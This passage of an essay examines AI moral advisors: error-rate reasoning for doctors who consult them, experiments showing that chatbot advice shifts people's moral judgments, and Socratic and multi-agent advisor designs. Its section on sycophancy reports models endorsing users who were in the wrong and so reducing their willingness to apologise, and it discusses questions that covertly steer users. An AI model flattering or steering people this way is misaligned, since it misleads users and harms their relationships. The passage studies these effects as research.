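His own verdict matters more when two advisors disagree. Suppose each advisor is right 80% of the time, and he and the advisors make errors independently. When the advisors disagree, neither is more likely to be right, so his own verdict can break the tie. If he follows them when they agree and relies on his own verdict when they don't, he is right in about 86 cases out of 100.

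All these figures depend on how often the errors coincide. They may coincide because the doctor and the machine rely on the same notes, in which an interpreter softened what the woman said, or because they learned from the same textbooks. Throughout the table, the doctor is right in 70 cases and a single advisor in 80, and only the number of cases in which both are wrong varies.

| In 100 cases | Independent errors | Some shared errors | Doctor shares all the advisor's errors |
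|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 56 | 64 | 70 |
| Both wrong | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Only the advisor right | 24 | 16 | 10 |
| Only the doctor right | 14 | 6 | 0 |
| Right when they agree | 90% | 82% | 78% |
| Advisor right when they differ | 63% | 73% | 100% |

As the doctor and the advisor share more errors, they agree more often, and their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. In the last column they agree in 90 cases out of 100, which must feel reassuring, but they are right in only 78% of those, slightly worse than the advisor's overall record. The doctor also can never catch any of the advisor's mistakes.

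The calculation also treats every mistake as equally bad. Suppose the errors are independent, the advisor recommends accepting the refusal, and the doctor thinks he should try again. If each option is right equally often and each judge is equally likely to err in either direction, there is a 63% chance that accepting is right. But wrongly accepting could let the woman die because of a misunderstanding, while wrongly trying again subjects her to one unwelcome conversation. If the first mistake is five times as bad as the second, which counts as one unit of harm, the expected harm is about 1.8 units from accepting (0.37 × 5) and 0.6 from trying again (0.63 × 1). The doctor should try again, even though the advisor is probably right. If Enoch's duty to reduce the risk of wrongdoing gives more weight to graver wrongs, it can require a doctor to go against the better judge.

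### What the patient can object to

On the outcome account, these numbers are most of what matters. A doctor who relies on his own judgment because he insists on understanding each case before he acts makes ten more wrong decisions in a hundred than one who follows the advisor. Understanding is still useful, but only because it may help him spot the advisor's mistakes. Five extra right decisions in a hundred would be worth some effort. If the 80% figure can be shown to be accurate, the outcome account rejects the main argument, that machine advice can't justify a decision because it leaves the decider without reasons to give.

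The reasons account closely fits Hills's view of understanding. To answer the woman, the doctor needs two of the six abilities. He has to explain the decision in his own words and see what follows if her situation differs from what he assumed. Neither a correct belief nor a sound record gives him these abilities. Howell's argument from character adds much less, because the woman can't reasonably complain that her doctor missed a chance to become more compassionate. Even if he feels nothing, he gives her what the reasons account requires by explaining his decision well and listening to her reply.

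Ursula is a harder case for the reasons account. If she were the doctor, she would probably treat the woman well but be unable to say why. Her decision would respond to the woman's confusion, unlike one that responds only to the oracle, but the account also requires her to give her reasons. A defender could let a more articulate colleague speak for her, since Howell describes her as deferring to other people for explanations. The colleague would be explaining what Ursula saw in the patient, which nobody could do for a doctor who saw only a recommendation.

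A hospital that holds the fair-procedure account could publish a rule that staff follow the advisor unless one of Lange's conditions applies. Patients might well accept this rule in advance if it meant fewer wrong decisions. The rule would also give them more ways to appeal than an oracle that staff must always obey, because a patient could point to a comparably reliable advisor that disagrees, or to something that nobody entered. The dialysis patient could say that there is nothing about her brother in the notes. Staff could easily check this, but someone would then have to understand the case to judge how much her experience should count.

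## What people do with moral advice from machines

Letting hospital staff override a machine advisor does little good if they stop thinking for themselves once they have read its advice. Psychologists have tested how much advice from a machine changes people's moral judgments, and whether the reasons given with it make a difference. In most of these experiments, people read about a moral problem, receive advice chosen by the researchers, and then say what should be done.

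### The man on the bridge

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked the first version of ChatGPT several times in December 2022, in slightly different words, whether it would be right to sacrifice one person to save five. Some answers supported the sacrifice and others opposed it. The researchers then showed people one of these answers and asked whether it would be right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would otherwise kill five people. Of those who knew that the advice came from ChatGPT, 63% approved of pushing the stranger after reading advice in favour of the sacrifice, compared with 25% after reading advice against it. When the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral advisor, the figures were 72% and 17%. People also underestimated how much the advice had influenced them.

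Other early work found similar effects. In *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, Ikeda (2024) ran two studies with 1,925 people and found that ChatGPT's advice influenced decisions about as much as an expert's, though not decisions based on negative emotions. People who worry a lot about being wrong were easier to sway, whether or not they trusted AI. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026), a doctoral thesis at the University of Regensburg, reviews further experiments by Krügel's group and others. In these, machine advice influenced people about as much as human advice, even when the researchers had described the machine as untrustworthy.

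One possible explanation is that chatbots argue well. Krügel's group tested this in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* by deleting the argument from ChatGPT's answers and leaving only the recommendation. The table shows how many of the 1,269 American participants approved of pushing the man.

| Stated source and form of the advice | Approved after advice to push | Approved after advice not to push |
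|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

Removing the argument from the advice made no significant difference, regardless of where people thought the advice came from. Krügel and his co-authors suggest that advice gives people an easy way out of a distressing choice, and that they find the justification afterwards.

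These effects are very large, but they probably overstate what advice usually does. The researchers counted only people who could correctly recall both the advice and its source, which excludes anyone who hardly read it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show how far each recommendation moved people from the view they would otherwise have held. Almost nobody ever has to decide whether to push a man off a bridge, so participants may have had no firm view to give up.

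### The uncle and the laptop

*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used more ordinary problems. In one, you have agreed to sell your old laptop to your uncle for $200, then find you could get $300 online. GPT-4o wrote four sentences of advice for each side. In the altruistic version, it wrote that keeping a promise builds trust and that the uncle's gratitude would be worth more than the money. In the selfish version, it described what an extra $100 could pay for and predicted that the uncle would understand.

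In their first study, 189 British adults read six such dilemmas with advice. Some thought ChatGPT had written the advice, and others thought it came from Frederick Shields, a man with a PhD in philosophy. Participants then marked what should be done on a 100-point scale from the selfish option to the altruistic one. Those who read selfish advice answered 13 to 15 points more selfishly than those who read altruistic advice, and the source made no significant difference. Yet participants rated the human's moral advice as more reliable than ChatGPT's, at 58 points out of 100 versus 51.

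The second study tested whether a bad record would weaken an advisor's influence. 490 people gave their own answer to the laptop dilemma or to a similar one about a used car. They then tried out a chatbot called AdviceAI, which was really GPT-4o. They asked it about two problems of their choice and saw its advice on a third. The researchers had instructed it to be useless for half of the participants. When one participant asked what to do about teammates who weren't pulling their weight, it recommended daily interpretive dance and at least three kinds of potted plant. Participants rated the useless version at −33 and the useful one at 38 on a scale from −50 to 50.

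Everyone then received the prepared advice on the original dilemma and answered it again. Landes and colleagues' coefficients imply that selfish advice moved people about 18 points towards the selfish option, whether AdviceAI's earlier advice had been useful or absurd. Altruistic advice moved them less, by about 6 points after useful advice and 11 after absurd advice, a difference that was not significant.

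So people trusted the bad advisor less but followed it just as much. They had some reason to, because its record was only three answers long and its last piece of advice was coherent. After reading that advice, people who had seen the useless version raised their rating of its quality from −33 to about 0, so they seem to have judged the new answer on its own merits. A doctor who had watched a hospital's system fail for a year would have far more evidence against it. Landes and colleagues picked these two dilemmas because the advice on them had worked in the first study, so the shifts are probably larger than they would be for everyday dilemmas in general.

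In the third study, 663 people used the good version of AdviceAI, and all of them received selfish advice. The researchers varied only what came after the recommendation.

| Support for selling online | Example from the laptop dilemma | Average change on the 100-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Good reasons | The extra $100 would be useful, and the uncle will understand | About 10 points towards the selfish option |
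| No reasons | A neutral summary of the two offers | 7 points towards the selfish option |
| Absurd reasons | Laptops become sentient and would resent a low price | 7 points towards the altruistic option |

Before the advice, the average answer was 25 points to the altruistic side of the scale's midpoint. Advice with good reasons was not significantly more persuasive than advice with no reasons. Absurd reasons moved answers away from the side they supported, but Landes and colleagues had not predicted this result and treat it with caution.

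### Deference or reasons too obvious to need stating

Landes and colleagues found that a recommendation changed people's minds about as much without reasons as with them. If the reasons had convinced people, removing them should have weakened the effect, so they infer that people deferred to the recommendation itself. But people did so only if nothing in the text showed that the advisor was talking nonsense. Landes and colleagues suggest that people ask whether advice "seems good enough" and, if it does, go along with it.

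This reading is plausible, but the reasons may instead have been redundant. Selling a laptop online brings more money, and the version without reasons mentioned both prices, so anyone told to take the better offer could work out why. People in both groups could therefore have responded to the reasons. A better test would use a consideration that people are unlikely to think of for themselves, like the dialysis patient's experience with her brother. If advice that mentioned it were no more persuasive than advice that left it out, the case for deference would be much stronger.

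Some people may also have wanted the extra $100 from the start and used the advice as an excuse, which isn't quite deference. This explanation would fit the second study, in which selfish advice moved people more than altruistic advice did. The third study could also easily have missed a small benefit from good reasons. It had only enough participants to detect a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation, and the 3-point gap was roughly a tenth of one.

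Participants moved away from the advice about sentient laptops, which would be odd if they were changing their answers simply because they guessed that the researchers expected it.

If people did defer, they deferred only partly. After selfish advice, given with good reasons or with none, the average answer was still 17 points on the altruistic side. Treating a recommendation as one consideration among several is close to what Lange recommends for reliable advisors, and philosophers who criticise moral deference object mainly to taking a verdict entirely on trust. But people seem to have given the recommendation the same weight whatever AdviceAI's record was, which is a problem.

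What people said about their own thinking didn't match how they answered. Participants who had read good reasons reported more rethinking because of the reasons than the other groups did, but their answers had not shifted significantly further than those of people who had read none. Participants also largely denied that the recommendation itself was a reason to change their answer. So a hospital can't find out whether its doctors weigh an advisor's reasons just by asking the doctors.

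### Distrust that does not protect people

Surveys regularly find that people don't want moral advice from machines. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, ran four studies with 2,604 people in all. In the first, 1,008 British adults read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby to keep enemy soldiers from finding a group in hiding. A human or an AI advisor then gave advice that appealed either to the greater good (the utilitarian view) or to the duty not to kill. Participants trusted the AI less than the human even when both gave the same advice. They were also less willing to rely on the AI in future and would blame someone more for following its advice.

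Utilitarian advisors of both kinds lost trust in cases like the crying baby, where killing one person is the means of saving the others. In these cases, 42% of participants favoured the sacrifice themselves, compared with 70% when the death was a side effect, such as when poisonous gas is diverted from a room with several people to a room with one. But once Myers and Everett allowed for whether participants agreed with the advice, they found that people trusted utilitarian advisors less in both types of case.

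Whether people agreed with the advisor mattered much more for their trust than whether the advisor was human. A standard conversion of the test statistics suggests that agreement accounted for 17% to 24% of the variation in trust that other factors left unexplained, and the type of advisor for only 1% to 5%. Even people who agreed with the AI tended to expect to disagree with it next time.

Myers and Everett measured how much people trusted the advisor, but not whether its advice changed their minds. The experiments by Krügel's group and by Landes and colleagues suggest that people's trust in an advisor doesn't always match its influence on them. For example, a doctor who says he doesn't trust the hospital's system may still be influenced by it.

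People also distrust AI advice less when they can read it, according to the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, which gave 642 people dilemmas that Appiah had answered in *The Ethicist*. One group saw only the dilemmas and preferred to get advice from an AI such as ChatGPT rather than a human expert 27% of the time. Another group read correctly labelled advice from GPT-4 and Appiah, and preferred GPT-4's in 47% of cases. Without labels, this rose to 54%.

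The jump from 27% to 47% is hard to interpret because the question also changed. The first group said whom they would want to ask, and the second said which of two answers was more useful. Only the difference between 47% and 54% isolates the effect of the label, and it is modest. In four of the twenty dilemmas, people liked the AI less after reading its advice. In those cases, the columnist said clearly what to do, while GPT-4's advice was more abstract.

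Wolff compared human and machine advice in four studies and found no meaningful difference in how much they persuaded. In the first, 1,168 participants, mostly German students, judged nine dilemmas after reading deontological advice (to follow a moral rule), utilitarian advice or none. Deontological advice reliably shifted their judgments, but utilitarian advice hardly did. This conflicts somewhat with the bridge experiments, where most people approved of pushing the man after advice to do so. Wolff averaged over easier and harder cases and included a group without advice, so the thesis better shows what advice adds across different problems. Advice also made people feel less responsible for their decisions in the less severe dilemmas, which matters if we leave decisions to people so that somebody answers for them.

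The second study extended the result to twenty everyday dilemmas involving people who were socially close or distant. In the third, participants received advice from a human and a machine at once. Most followed the advice when the two agreed. When the two disagreed, participants went by the content of the advice and how helpful they found it, without favouring the human. In the fourth, participants decided before seeing the advice, and many changed their decision when the advice opposed it.

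### Chatbots with a moral outlook

A single recommendation may change one answer without changing a person's general outlook. Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, tested whether repeated conversations can change that outlook. They built two chatbots from GPT-4o, one that always reasoned from moral rules and one that always reasoned from consequences. In the first study, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots, usually for two or three exchanges, and judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 alone again.

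Lyu and colleagues measured utilitarian and deontological outlooks separately, because someone who refuses to sacrifice one person for five may care a lot about rules or very little about outcomes. In half the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm. In the other half, a similar act would do too little good to justify the harm, so both outlooks reject it. Suppose a woman rejects the act in 9 of the 10 dilemmas where both outlooks reject it and in 5 of the other 10. Her utilitarian score is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, since the better outcome changed her answer in 40% of cases. Her deontological score is how often she rejects harm when the outcome doesn't determine her answer, 0.5 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about 0.83.

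Each chatbot raised the score for its own outlook and left the other score roughly unchanged. Immediately after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in deontological score and 0.98 in utilitarian score. Two weeks later, the differences were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues describe the decay as slight, but the deontological gap had shrunk by about two fifths. Participants also judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, so some of the lasting difference may have come from remembering particular answers.

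A second study, with 274 Americans, included a group that judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. Compared with this group, the rule-based chatbot raised deontological scores by 0.77 standard deviations, and the other chatbot raised utilitarian scores by 0.67. Participants then rated 11 proposed policies that the chatbots had not discussed. Those with higher deontological scores tended to be less supportive of changes as different as abortion rights, mandatory vaccination and gun restrictions. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people had become warier of endorsing anything that might break a moral rule. But their analysis isolates the chatbot's effect through the deontological score, which other influences could cancel out, so it doesn't show that talking to the rule-based chatbot lowered support for the policies overall.

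Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested persuasion on 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about acts they had rated above the midpoint and stricter about those they had rated below it. Lenient ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 after the conversation and to 4.7 two weeks later. Strict ratings fell from 7.5 to 7.0 and then to 6.8. Ratings of acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot stayed the same.

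Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, and this chatbot always pushed towards the middle, so drift could explain the change. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this, because their ratings started near the midpoint, at about 5.4. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses rule drift out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing. That is weak evidence, because people can notice an attempt to persuade them and still like whoever is making it.

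### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot may also influence people by flattering them or agreeing with them too readily, which researchers call sycophancy. This matters for people like Jason, who is wondering whether to apologise to his sister-in-law.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, all now old. Across a large set of questions, the models endorsed what users had done or planned 49% more often than people did. The researchers also used 2,000 posts from the Reddit forum that Jason's question imitates, choosing only posts where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models took the poster's side in 51% of them.

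Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined being at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the difference between the approval and disapproval groups on seven-point scales.

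| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined quarrel, warm or neutral tone (804 people) | +2.0 | −1.5 |
| Imagined quarrel, "human" or "AI" reply (801 people) | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.0 | −0.5 |

The effects were smallest for real conflicts, where people knew the other person and had their own memories to rely on. Neither the tone of the reply nor whether people thought it came from a human or an AI affected either measure, though people trusted the supposed human more. In letters to the other person, 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approving ones. A preprint of the same work, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), offers a partial explanation: the approving replies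 mentioned the other person and their point of view less often.

The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to read neutral replies as approval. They therefore can't show how much of the gap comes from flattery and how much from criticism. Nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, either. Some participants may have been right not to apologise, and a chatbot that disapproved of everyone would have misled them. The experiments do show that a person's view of their own conduct can depend on whether a chatbot flatters or criticises them.

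People rated the approving chatbot's answers as better and said they were 13% more likely to use it again, which gives companies a reason to keep it approving. Cheng told Stanford (2026) that people might lose the skills to handle difficult social situations, though the experiments didn't test for this. Longer use may slightly change whom people ask for advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot over three weeks or used none. All groups still preferred to ask friends and family, but that preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale in the sycophantic group than in the neutral one (0.19 standard deviations). This seemed to be because people felt understood, not because they had become more certain of their views.

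*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an economics experiment with 1,500 people in 30 settings, found that sycophantic AI advice still brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Suppose one person would give 30% of a sum to charity and another 70%, and unbiased advice would be 50%. A sycophantic advisor might recommend 40% to the first and 60% to the second. If each moves halfway towards the advice, they end up at 35% and 65%. The effect was weaker when the advice was more sycophantic, and users seemed to allow for the flattery to some extent. But many moral questions have no middle option, and a chatbot that tells both sides of a family quarrel they were right does not bring them closer together.

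### What the person adds

Most of these experiments used hypothetical cases and lasted less than an hour. The participants were students or paid online survey takers, mainly in Britain, the United States and Germany, and the chatbots are now out of date. Newer models may persuade better or flatter less. There is little evidence about what people do after receiving the advice. Akbulut and colleagues cite work by Luettgau's group in which people who talked with a chatbot for 20 minutes later reported following its advice on health, careers and relationships, but this evidence relies on self-reports.

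None of these experiments tested doctors or ethics committees on real patients' cases. Professionals know more about their cases than a participant who reads a four-sentence scenario about a laptop, and they have to answer for the result, but it is unclear whether this makes them more independent. Landes and colleagues think people may defer more in medical dilemmas because these are so complicated. Wolff cites research on televised competitions in which people gave outside recommendations more weight than their own judgment, perhaps because they didn't want to be the one who ignored good advice.

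If doctors behave like Landes and colleagues' participants, they would catch some errors but miss the most important ones. Suppose an advisor is wrong in 20 cases out of 100, and gives absurd reasons in 2 of them and sensible-sounding reasons in the other 18. A doctor with the error rates assumed earlier, whose errors are independent of the advisor's, would have been right about 14 of the 20 on his own. But if he reads the advice first and accepts anything that seems good enough, he will stop at most 2 of the errors. The hospital may believe that the doctor and the advisor have each judged the case, when the doctor has only checked that the advice made sense.

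This exaggerates, because people in the laptop study moved only part of the way, and on average they still favoured the uncle. But a shift of 7 or 10 points could easily change the decision of someone who is torn, though not of someone who is sure, and people who are torn are the most likely to ask for advice.

A sycophantic advisor causes the opposite problem. If the doctor says he thinks he should accept the woman's refusal and the advisor agrees, he has learned nothing, because it might also have agreed if he had said the reverse. He will probably still feel more confident. He would learn more by describing the case without giving his own view.

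Writing down his view before he saw the advice would also help. Wolff's fourth study suggests that this wouldn't stop him from changing his mind, and sometimes he should change it. But he would know when he had changed it, and could ask himself what was in the advice about this patient that he hadn't already considered.

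## Advisors that ask questions and give reasons

Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, propose an assistant that has the user answer first, then questions that answer without offering its own, leaving the user "the first and the final word". They were reacting to advisors like Giubilini and Savulescu's, which only require the user to accept or reject a recommendation. She doesn't need to understand how the recommendation follows from her values, so if the software stopped working, she might decide little better than she did before using it. These advisors also don't encourage her to question those values.

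### What the Socratic assistant checks

The assistant would have six jobs. It would check factual claims against large databases, point out words with more than one meaning, and test whether the conclusion follows from the premises. It would compare the user's judgment with the main positions in ethics, common opinion, and the law, so that the user thinks harder before departing from them. It would use sensors to warn the user of things that impair judgment, such as hunger or lack of sleep. Once the user had decided, it would advise on how to carry out the decision. Most of the sample questions are short, such as "What makes you think that?" and "Is this your last reason?"

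Lara and Deckers cite an older teaching program about Dax Cowart, a real patient who had suffered severe burns in an accident. He insisted on his right to stop the painful treatment that others had imposed on him. The program showed interviews with Cowart, his doctor, his lawyer and his mother. From time to time it asked whether the staff should let him die, then presented material that might make the user reconsider.

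*Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara, 2021) describes a later version, SocrAI, which stays neutral about what is valuable and checks only how the user reasons. It also uses virtual reality to help users imagine what other people think and feel, so the doctor might experience his own consultation from the patient's bed. The earlier paper suggested that people would trust an assistant more if its personality resembled theirs. Lara rejects this because attachment makes people dependent and easier to manipulate. SocrAI would have no human or animal form and wouldn't imitate the user's moods, and the user could stop it at any point to ask where a fact came from.

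According to a Nautilus interview given after ChatGPT had become famous, nobody had developed SocrAI commercially, though some companies had contacted Lara. Much of the design no longer needs a special product, since a user can tell a general-purpose chatbot to ask questions and not give its opinion.

### The dialysis doctor answers some questions

Suppose the doctor writes that he has decided to accept the woman's refusal. The assistant asks why, and he answers that she is competent and has heard the explanation four times. It asks whether by "competent" he means that she is able to decide or that she has understood her illness. He means that she is able to decide. The assistant then asks what she expects to happen without dialysis, and he realises that he doesn't know.

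He changes his answer and decides to ask her what she expects, correct any mistake, and then leave the subject alone. The assistant asks whether he would also go back to a patient who had *agreed* to dialysis without understanding it. He admits he probably wouldn't, and has to work out whether he cares about her understanding or only about getting her to agree. Finally, it asks how long he has been awake. He has been up for twenty hours, so he decides to sleep before seeing her, provided she is stable enough to wait.

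### Pointing at the window

In *Rage against the authority machines*, Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024) defend the Socratic design with an account of how people learn from each other. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, she has to trust him, but if he points at the window, she can see for herself. This is Hills's distinction between passing on a belief ("deference") and leading someone to first-hand knowledge ("inspiration"). An authority machine issues principles or instructions for the user to take at face value, while an inspiration machine helps users make up their own minds.

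Even an unreliable source can provide useful inspiration. Whenever Sonja, a biologist, writes a paper, Rahij jokes that she has messed up the statistics. One day the joke prompts her to review her analysis, and she finds a real mistake. A mediocre chatbot could similarly lead the doctor to a gap in his notes. But Sonja usually laughs and does nothing, whereas she would check at once if a colleague trained in statistics asked about her tests. So an inspiration machine needs enough authority for people to take its questions seriously, but not so much that they simply obey it.

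Landes, Voinea and Uszkai add an argument from Fileva to the usual objections to deference. Members of a community owe each other their own moral reasoning, so someone who only defers is free-riding on everyone else's. The argument applies well to a hospital ethics committee, where the family gets only one opinion if all five members follow the same system.

The wording of an output doesn't show which kind of machine produced it. The question "Are you sure you want to order steak instead of vegan pizza?" can convey a moral verdict, while a flat statement that steak is right because it gives the most pleasure can be useful to someone who treats it as a claim to argue with. The distinction therefore depends largely on the user's attitude, which a designer can influence but not control, so a tired doctor could treat even SocrAI as an authority machine.

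### A Stoic, a Confucian and the user

Volkman and Gabriels (2023), in *AI Moral Enhancement*, agree that a machine should improve the user's judgment instead of replacing it, but they find a neutral questioner bland. The real Socrates had a point of view and was "a philosopher, not a neutral librarian". They propose several AI mentors, each trained in a different tradition, that would debate each other and the user. A virtual Epictetus might ask the dialysis doctor which parts of the outcome are up to him, and a virtual Confucius might ask what role the patient's children should have in the conversation.

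A user who knows that a question comes from a Stoic can take that outlook into account, which is harder when the questioner claims to have none. A user who chose a single mentor would face the same problem as Sartre's young man, who partly chose his answer by choosing which priest to ask. The debate between mentors is meant to prevent this, though someone still has to decide which traditions to include. The mentors would also have to represent their traditions well, and in the MoReBench tests some models were far better than others at reasoning within Aristotle's ethics.

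Volkman and Gabriels would judge success the way teachers judge a philosophy student, by qualities such as clarity and sensitivity in discussion. They accept that competing mentors may make moral improvement harder, and they think a philosopher's proper role is to make things harder. The dialysis patient might reply that she needs a doctor who treats her well, regardless of how well he discusses ethics.

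### Losing the skill

Much of the case for these designs rests on the fear of moral deskilling, the loss of moral judgment through lack of practice. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, proposed moral deskilling as a hypothesis, with examples from automated weapons, new media and social robots. People need moral skills to develop practical wisdom and good character, and they acquire those skills by using them. Vallor also thought technology could build moral skills, but doubted that markets and culture were encouraging this.

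Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman have a related worry about *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which is the ability to weigh the particulars of a situation and judge well. A judge who follows sentencing software does less judging, and they think this would be a loss even if the software were fairer than the judge. They take seriously the objection that people hurt by bad judgments may care more about fair results than about whether anyone gets practice at judging. They answer that people also value being able to judge, and that losing practice in some settings may weaken judgment in all of them.

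The dialysis patient has little reason to accept worse treatment so that her doctor can practise. Later patients might benefit from that practice, especially when the system is down. This supports training doctors on past or invented cases, where nobody gets hurt, more than it supports withholding advice while they treat patients.

Yang, in *Against Moral Deference*, replies to Eisikovits and Feldman that artificial moral agents could help people develop practical wisdom under the right accountability structure. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, argues against Vallor that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do than by stopping individuals from developing good traits. For example, if a hospital bought an advisor and abolished its ethics committee, each doctor might judge as well as before, but they would no longer have a place to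 work through a case together.

There is almost no direct evidence of moral deskilling. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai cite a study which found that habitual GPS use harmed people's spatial memory, but that is evidence about navigation. They also mention professional Go players who improved after watching how AI programs played, which suggests that machines can build skill too. But Go players can tell from their results whether a new idea works, which people often can't do with a new moral idea. Humanising Machine Intelligence's *TWCF Project Description*, from the Australian National University, treats the effect of "moral automation" on moral skill as an open question.

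A proper test would measure people's moral judgment, give half of them an advisor for several months, then take it away and measure everyone again. The researchers would need an agreed measure of moral skill, which is as hard to find for people as for machines.

### An advisor built on reflective equilibrium

Kim and Ahn (2026), in *Implementing a Cognitively Grounded Artificial Moral Advisor*, took a different approach. Their system, CREA, works through a dilemma itself, shows its reasoning and gives a recommendation. It follows 20 steps based on Rawls's reflective equilibrium and on Jean Piaget's theory that thinking develops when new experience upsets an existing balance. The steps form four stages:

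- **Cognitive (steps 1–6).** The system forms a first judgment, finds relevant ethical principles and checks whether they conflict with it. If they don't, it skips to the final stage.
- **Reflective (steps 7–15).** It looks for alternatives and scores the considerations for and against each one. If it can't reconcile the judgment with the principles, it stops and explains why.
- **Equilibration (steps 16–17).** It adopts a judgment if the score in favour exceeds the score against by at least 30 points. Otherwise it adjusts the candidates further.
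- **Evaluation (steps 18–20).** It reviews the result for consistency, justification and likely outcomes.

At five of the steps, one model drafts an answer, four models from other companies write their own, and the first model combines them. The full version can also search a library of ethical principles and an archive of its earlier deliberations. Kim and Ahn compared it with three simpler versions on 20 dilemmas, running each version 500 times. The table compares the simplest version, in which one model did everything, with the full version.

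| Average score out of 5 | One model | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 4.68 | 4.81 |
| Justifiability | 4.63 | 4.83 |
| Alignment with ethical principles | 4.11 | 4.24 |
| Procedural validity (how well it carried out the steps) | 4.57 | 4.10 |
| Mean of the four | 4.50 | 4.49 |

Consulting several models improved the first three scores, but dividing the work among specialised agents that all used the same model didn't. The library and archive added only small gains, and the archive could contain earlier runs on the same dilemma the system was working on.

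The drop in procedural validity may be due more to the scoring than to the system. Evaluators saw all 20 steps together for the single model but only one step at a time for the other versions, so they couldn't properly check whether a step followed from an earlier one they hadn't seen.

More seriously, the five models that produced the advice also graded it. In an earlier test of the 20 steps, five human experts gave an average of 3.85 for procedure, compared with 4.25 from the models. Kim and Ahn state that their scores don't establish that the advice is morally sound, and they didn't test whether it helps anyone deliberate.

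CREA also raises a philosophical difficulty, because Rawls meant people to adjust their own principles and judgments. CREA instead adjusts judgments that the models produced and gives the doctor the result. The doctor may find the reasoning useful, but he did not reach the equilibrium himself.

### Questions that steer

A machine that never recommends anything can still influence a decision through the questions it asks. The questions in the sample exchange were all fair, but they mostly pushed the doctor towards another conversation. The assistant could just as fairly have asked how many times the woman must refuse before he believes her, or whether he would raise dialysis again if her children weren't angry with him.

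One of Lara and Deckers's sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" The first campaigners against slavery could have answered yes without learning anything. Even the check on logic favours some moral theories over others. If a user justifies one act by everyone's happiness and another by respect for persons whatever the effect on happiness, the assistant is supposed to ask for a higher criterion that unites them. W. D. Ross, whose theory underlies MedEthEx, recognised no such criterion, so a follower of Ross could be consistent and still fail the check.

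Lara recognises a stronger form of steering, "hypernudging", in which a system learns from a person's past behaviour how to make an option more appealing. SocrAI would also learn from experience which tactics get users to argue more precisely. It isn't obvious how it could learn this without also learning which questions make people give in.

The user can guard against being steered by asking what a question assumes, and then asking for the best question on the other side. Designers could also compare doctors who start from opposite answers. Suppose 40 out of 100 who began by accepting the refusal changed their minds, but only 5 out of 100 who began by wanting to try again did. Someone would have to read the questions to tell whether the assistant was steering the doctors or there were better reasons for trying again.

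### Decisions that can't wait

The transplant surgeon woken at 3 a.m. had no time to examine his idea of fairness. CREA's full version averaged about three and a half minutes per run, and the surgeon would still have had to read the output. A Socratic dialogue depends on the user's answers, so faster software would barely shorten it. Volkman and Gabriels accept that urgency sometimes justifies giving up other things, even accuracy, for speed.

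The surgeon could use a Socratic assistant when he has time, to work through old cases and settle what he thinks about past drinking or dependants. He could also use it to review a decision the next day. This suits Lara's aim of teaching people to decide without help, but it doesn't help a surgeon who has to make a decision without having prepared this way.

### Reasons that nobody weighs

In the laptop experiments, giving people good reasons persuaded them no more than giving none, so an advisor can supply excellent reasons to a reader who ignores them. This is a particular risk for CREA, which gives up to twenty steps of reasoning and a conclusion. A busy doctor may well read only the conclusion, and a justifiability score of 4.83 is not evidence that he read the reasoning.

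A Socratic assistant gives the doctor no conclusion to copy, which is probably the best argument for the design. But the doctor can still type whatever ends the questioning soonest. Lara admits that many users may find the process discouraging, and that it will appeal mainly to people who already think an unexamined life isn't worth living. Those people may need it least, and everyone else can get an answer from an ordinary chatbot instead.

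The Socratic and multi-mentor proposals are theoretical, so it is unknown whether questions make people weigh reasons better than advice does. Researchers could give some doctors a recommendation with reasons and others only questions, then have both groups consider, without help, a new case in which a patient refuses dialysis because of what she saw it do to her brother. The questions would have taught the doctors something if those who answered them were more likely to notice that this patient understands dialysis quite well.

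### What a transcript adds

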